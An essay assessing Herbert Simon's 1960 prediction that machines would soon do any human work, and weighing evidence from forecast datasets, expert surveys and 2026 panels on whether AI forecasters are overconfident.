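Machines have come much closer to doing every kind of intellectual work than every kind of physical work. In 2020, Conversable Economist judged that they were still well short of the general ability Simon described in 1957. Language models have since closed much of that gap. R1 could only configure computers, whereas a single model of 2026 can write software, translate a letter, summarise a contract and work through a mathematical proof without anyone writing separate rules for each task.

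AI models can now do a large and growing share of intellectual work, but not yet "any work that a man can do". They make mistakes that a competent person would avoid, and people still direct and check much of their work. Simon made his forecast sixty-six years ago, so even if machines could do any human work tomorrow, it would have taken more than three times as long as the twenty years he allowed.

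The forecast is still far from true for physical work. According to Staples's report of his 1983 talk, Simon said that robotics would become revolutionary once robots could sense and handle things flexibly enough to work without carefully prepared surroundings. Robots in 2026 still do most of their work in places that people have arranged for them, such as factories and warehouses. A roofer or a home nurse works with a different building or patient every day, and no robot can yet do all of either job.

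## Does the forecast show that experts are overconfident about AI?

Writers today usually quote Simon's sentence to make a point about AI forecasters in general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell includes it in a list of overconfident predictions in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers at Google DeepMind quote it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), just before judging that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record". Both papers correctly date the sentence to 1960.

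Overconfidence is harder to prove than error, because it means being more certain than one's record supports, and one missed deadline isn't much of a record. The DeepMind researchers therefore also cite Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), a study of many forecasts. That paper doesn't discuss Simon, and its 2014 sequel cites only his 1955 article on rational choice. The claim that experts in general are overconfident about AI therefore has to depend on Armstrong and Sotala's wider evidence.

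### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of Armstrong and Sotala and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which only 95 were timeline forecasts. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a survey, he used the median answer. If a forecaster gave a date only for something less or more than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

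Armstrong had to decide how to interpret vague phrases, such as whether "within thirty years" meant a range or a final date. Simon's "within twenty years" poses the same problem, since it gives 1980 as a deadline but 1970 as the midpoint of a range. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invited other people to make their own estimates and mentioned that the list included his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

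Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts of human-level AI were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. This was true of 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of dates, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

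Simon's twenty years falls in the middle of the range forecasters choose most often. One popular explanation is that predicting success in about twenty years makes the work sound important without risking embarrassment before the forecaster retires. This doesn't fit Simon very well, because he was about 44 when he made the forecast and was still teaching at Carnegie Mellon when the deadline passed.

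### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts whatever the data showed. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is much better on tasks that people repeat often, can break into parts and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has ever seen human-level AI arrive, and someone who predicts it may wait decades to learn the result. In 1960 Simon's ten-year predictions of 1957 still had seven years to run, so he had no feedback on those either.

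Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can often estimate how long a job will take if they know what work it involves, but they can't easily predict when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to solve it, and noted that mathematicians seldom make such estimates.

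In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes a panel of experts who had estimated the chance that AI would solve or help solve one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Insight was as hard to date as Armstrong and Sotala thought, but it can come sooner than experts expect as well as later, so their argument supports wide uncertainty rather than long timelines.

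### Errors in the comparison

The finding that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each person reached the forecast instead. It marked 62 entries as "expert authority", which matches the number of experts they counted. An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups.

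Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. The DeepMind researchers nevertheless repeated the original finding in 2025, nine years after Grace's correction.

Armstrong sorted the forecasts again into four groups. "General AI researchers" in the table are those working specifically towards human-level AI.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
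| General AI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build human-level AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. They may have known more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimists.

The comparison with failed forecasts has a different flaw, which Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, explains in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Short-range forecasts come due first, so they are overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up half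 of these failures but only a third of all the forecasts. So if failed forecasts look like the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, forecasting habits must have changed over time. This undermines their inference that recent forecasts share the faults of the old ones.

Judging forecasters by their failures is also flawed for a more basic reason. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast that has come due must have failed, however good the forecasters are. Suppose ten forecasts are spaced evenly from 1985 to 2075, and human-level AI arrives in 2030. By 2012, all three forecasts that have come due (1985, 1995 and 2005) are wrong, even though the average of the ten is exactly right.

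This doesn't clear Simon of overconfidence, since his forecast is already 46 years late, or the other people who made public forecasts in his day. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 forecasts, after AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys and entries that weren't about general AI. The median forecast is thirty years, and all six from before 1980 are shorter. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been one in 64.

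### Who gets into the record

Famous failed forecasts are not a fair sample of what experts believed. If a group of scientists in 1960 had declined to name a date, hardly anyone would quote them now. Even a thorough search for forecasts misses such people. Armstrong pointed out in his blog post *AI timeline predictions* that early doubters often called AI impossible. They gave no date, so they do not appear on his graph.

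Forecasts with extreme wording are also more likely to become famous. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found many other reasons to distrust the article, including that the reporter misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

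Muehlhauser found AI Impacts' edited collection narrow too. Of its 65 forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the original data worked for an institute with ties to the last two groups, and might have found different forecasts if they had known different people. They also did much of the work without primary sources. Muehlhauser often found that primary and secondary sources disagreed, and he found several forecasts missing from the collection.

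AI Impacts tried to measure the selection effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements did, typically by about a decade, and the rest roughly agreed. AI Impacts suggests the gap arises because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. A ten-year bias is too small to account for Simon's error, but it helps to explain why his forecast is so much better known than the cautious ones.

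### The Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five predictions closely and asked how reliable each would have looked at the time. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Minsky, John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted ten men to spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these.

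Armstrong and colleagues thought that a sensible observer would have trusted the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, because the proposers included people who had designed computers and knew from experience what the machines could do, and because they had divided the problem into parts. But in their 2014 paper they call the proposal's predictions "very wrong". They suggest that the proposers had captured part of an idea such as language in a formal model and assumed they could capture the rest. Simon made much the same leap when he went from a program that proved theorems to a forecast about all human work. The verdict is a little harsh on the proposal, which promised only an advance, and Simon's own Logic Theorist, running by August 1956, was surely an advance in problem solving.

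Dreyfus, by contrast, had no background in AI, and an observer in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt him. Armstrong and colleagues found his criticisms remarkably accurate, and for the right reasons, but thought he was overconfident in concluding that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. From their five cases, they concluded that all the predictors were overconfident and that it is very hard to tell at the time which predictions to believe. But they chose famous predictions, which, like any list of famous failures, may not be representative of expert predictions in general.

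Armstrong and colleagues' best evidence of overconfidence concerns Kurzweil, who in 1999 published many predictions for 2009. They divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil had commissioned reviews that put his score at 102 out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. A 42% success rate may be respectable for specific ten-year predictions, but it is far below what he believed he had achieved. Simon showed the same overconfidence on a smaller scale in believing that three of his four predictions from 1957 had come true on time.

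### What one miss can show

Simon did not say how likely he thought his forecast was. The miss is much stronger evidence of overconfidence if he was 95% sure than if he was 60% sure. Even with a stated probability, a single forecast would not be enough to measure overconfidence. That takes many forecasts, to check whether the things a person calls 90% likely happen about nine times in ten.

Simon sounds sure of his forecast. He wrote "will be capable" without adding "probably", and he reprinted the sentence five years later. This is a fair reason to suspect overconfidence, although it doesn't show how overconfident he may have been.

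The British mathematician I. J. Good is a better example, because he gave a margin of error. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. Both ranges have passed. In 1977 McCarthy gave a much wider range, expecting AI to take between five and 500 years. His forecast is unlikely to be wrong, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

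### Did Simon speak for the field?

Several leading researchers shared Simon's optimism. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

Other people expected much less than Simon did. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that had also estimated 1980, but for when machines might be able to do much thinking of military significance on their own.

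At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce called these nice bets but asked how long he would have to wait. He remained unconvinced and said he did not know what was going to happen. Pierce was not an AI researcher and had begun by admitting that he was no expert on computers, so his example shows that a well-informed outsider could resist the optimists, but not that they were a minority within AI.

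The views of Shannon, the founder of information theory, are harder to classify. On the same panel he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. In 1963 he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser therefore counts him among the sceptics. But Mitchell quotes Shannon in 1961 as confidently expecting something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. He may have imagined a robot that was impressive but not very clever, or he may have been inconsistent.

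A survey is better evidence than the forecasts of a few famous researchers. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near AI, when computers would show adult human intelligence, and he published the results the next year. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 years. Grace (2015) counts 63 answers in *Michie and overoptimism* and points out that the median was fifty years, or 2022. That was later than the median in almost every survey since. Armstrong's method had counted the whole survey as one forecast, with the same weight as a single journalist's opinion.

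The respondents had few options to choose from, so some who chose fifty years may have meant thirty-five. They had also seen twelve more years of research than Simon had in 1960, and might have been more hopeful if asked then. The survey shows that experts had not simply gone on predicting AI in twenty years, but not that Simon's colleagues disagreed with him when he wrote the sentence. Most of the answers have turned out too early, but the median answer was off by far less than Simon's forecast.

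Many experts later became even more cautious. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll taken at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Only 7% of respondents thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years, while 41% thought it would take more than 50.

### Forecasts in 2026

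Experts now expect such machines sooner than they once did, and many surveys ask them for probabilities. In April and May 2026, the organisers of the panel that had considered the Millennium Prize problems asked it about human-level AI. They defined this as a system that could outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of very roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

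AI researchers' recent forecasts are far more cautious than Simon's, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do so for every occupation. The two questions sound almost the same, but the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Their beliefs can't be very firm if the wording shifts them by 69 years.

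Short-range forecasts can be checked soon after they are made, which gives forecasters feedback that Simon lacked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one-year forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly about right, and that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as people who expected it later. The accuracy of these one-year forecasts therefore doesn't show which group is right about the longer term.

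Some recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Simon's error. The 2026 panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recorded a forecast of 33% on a coding benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey.

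The heads of AI companies have generally named earlier dates than the panel. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Like Simon, Amodei gave a date without a probability.

Independent observers disagree as well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) abandoned a slower forecast and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert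 before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, eighty years after Simon's forecast.
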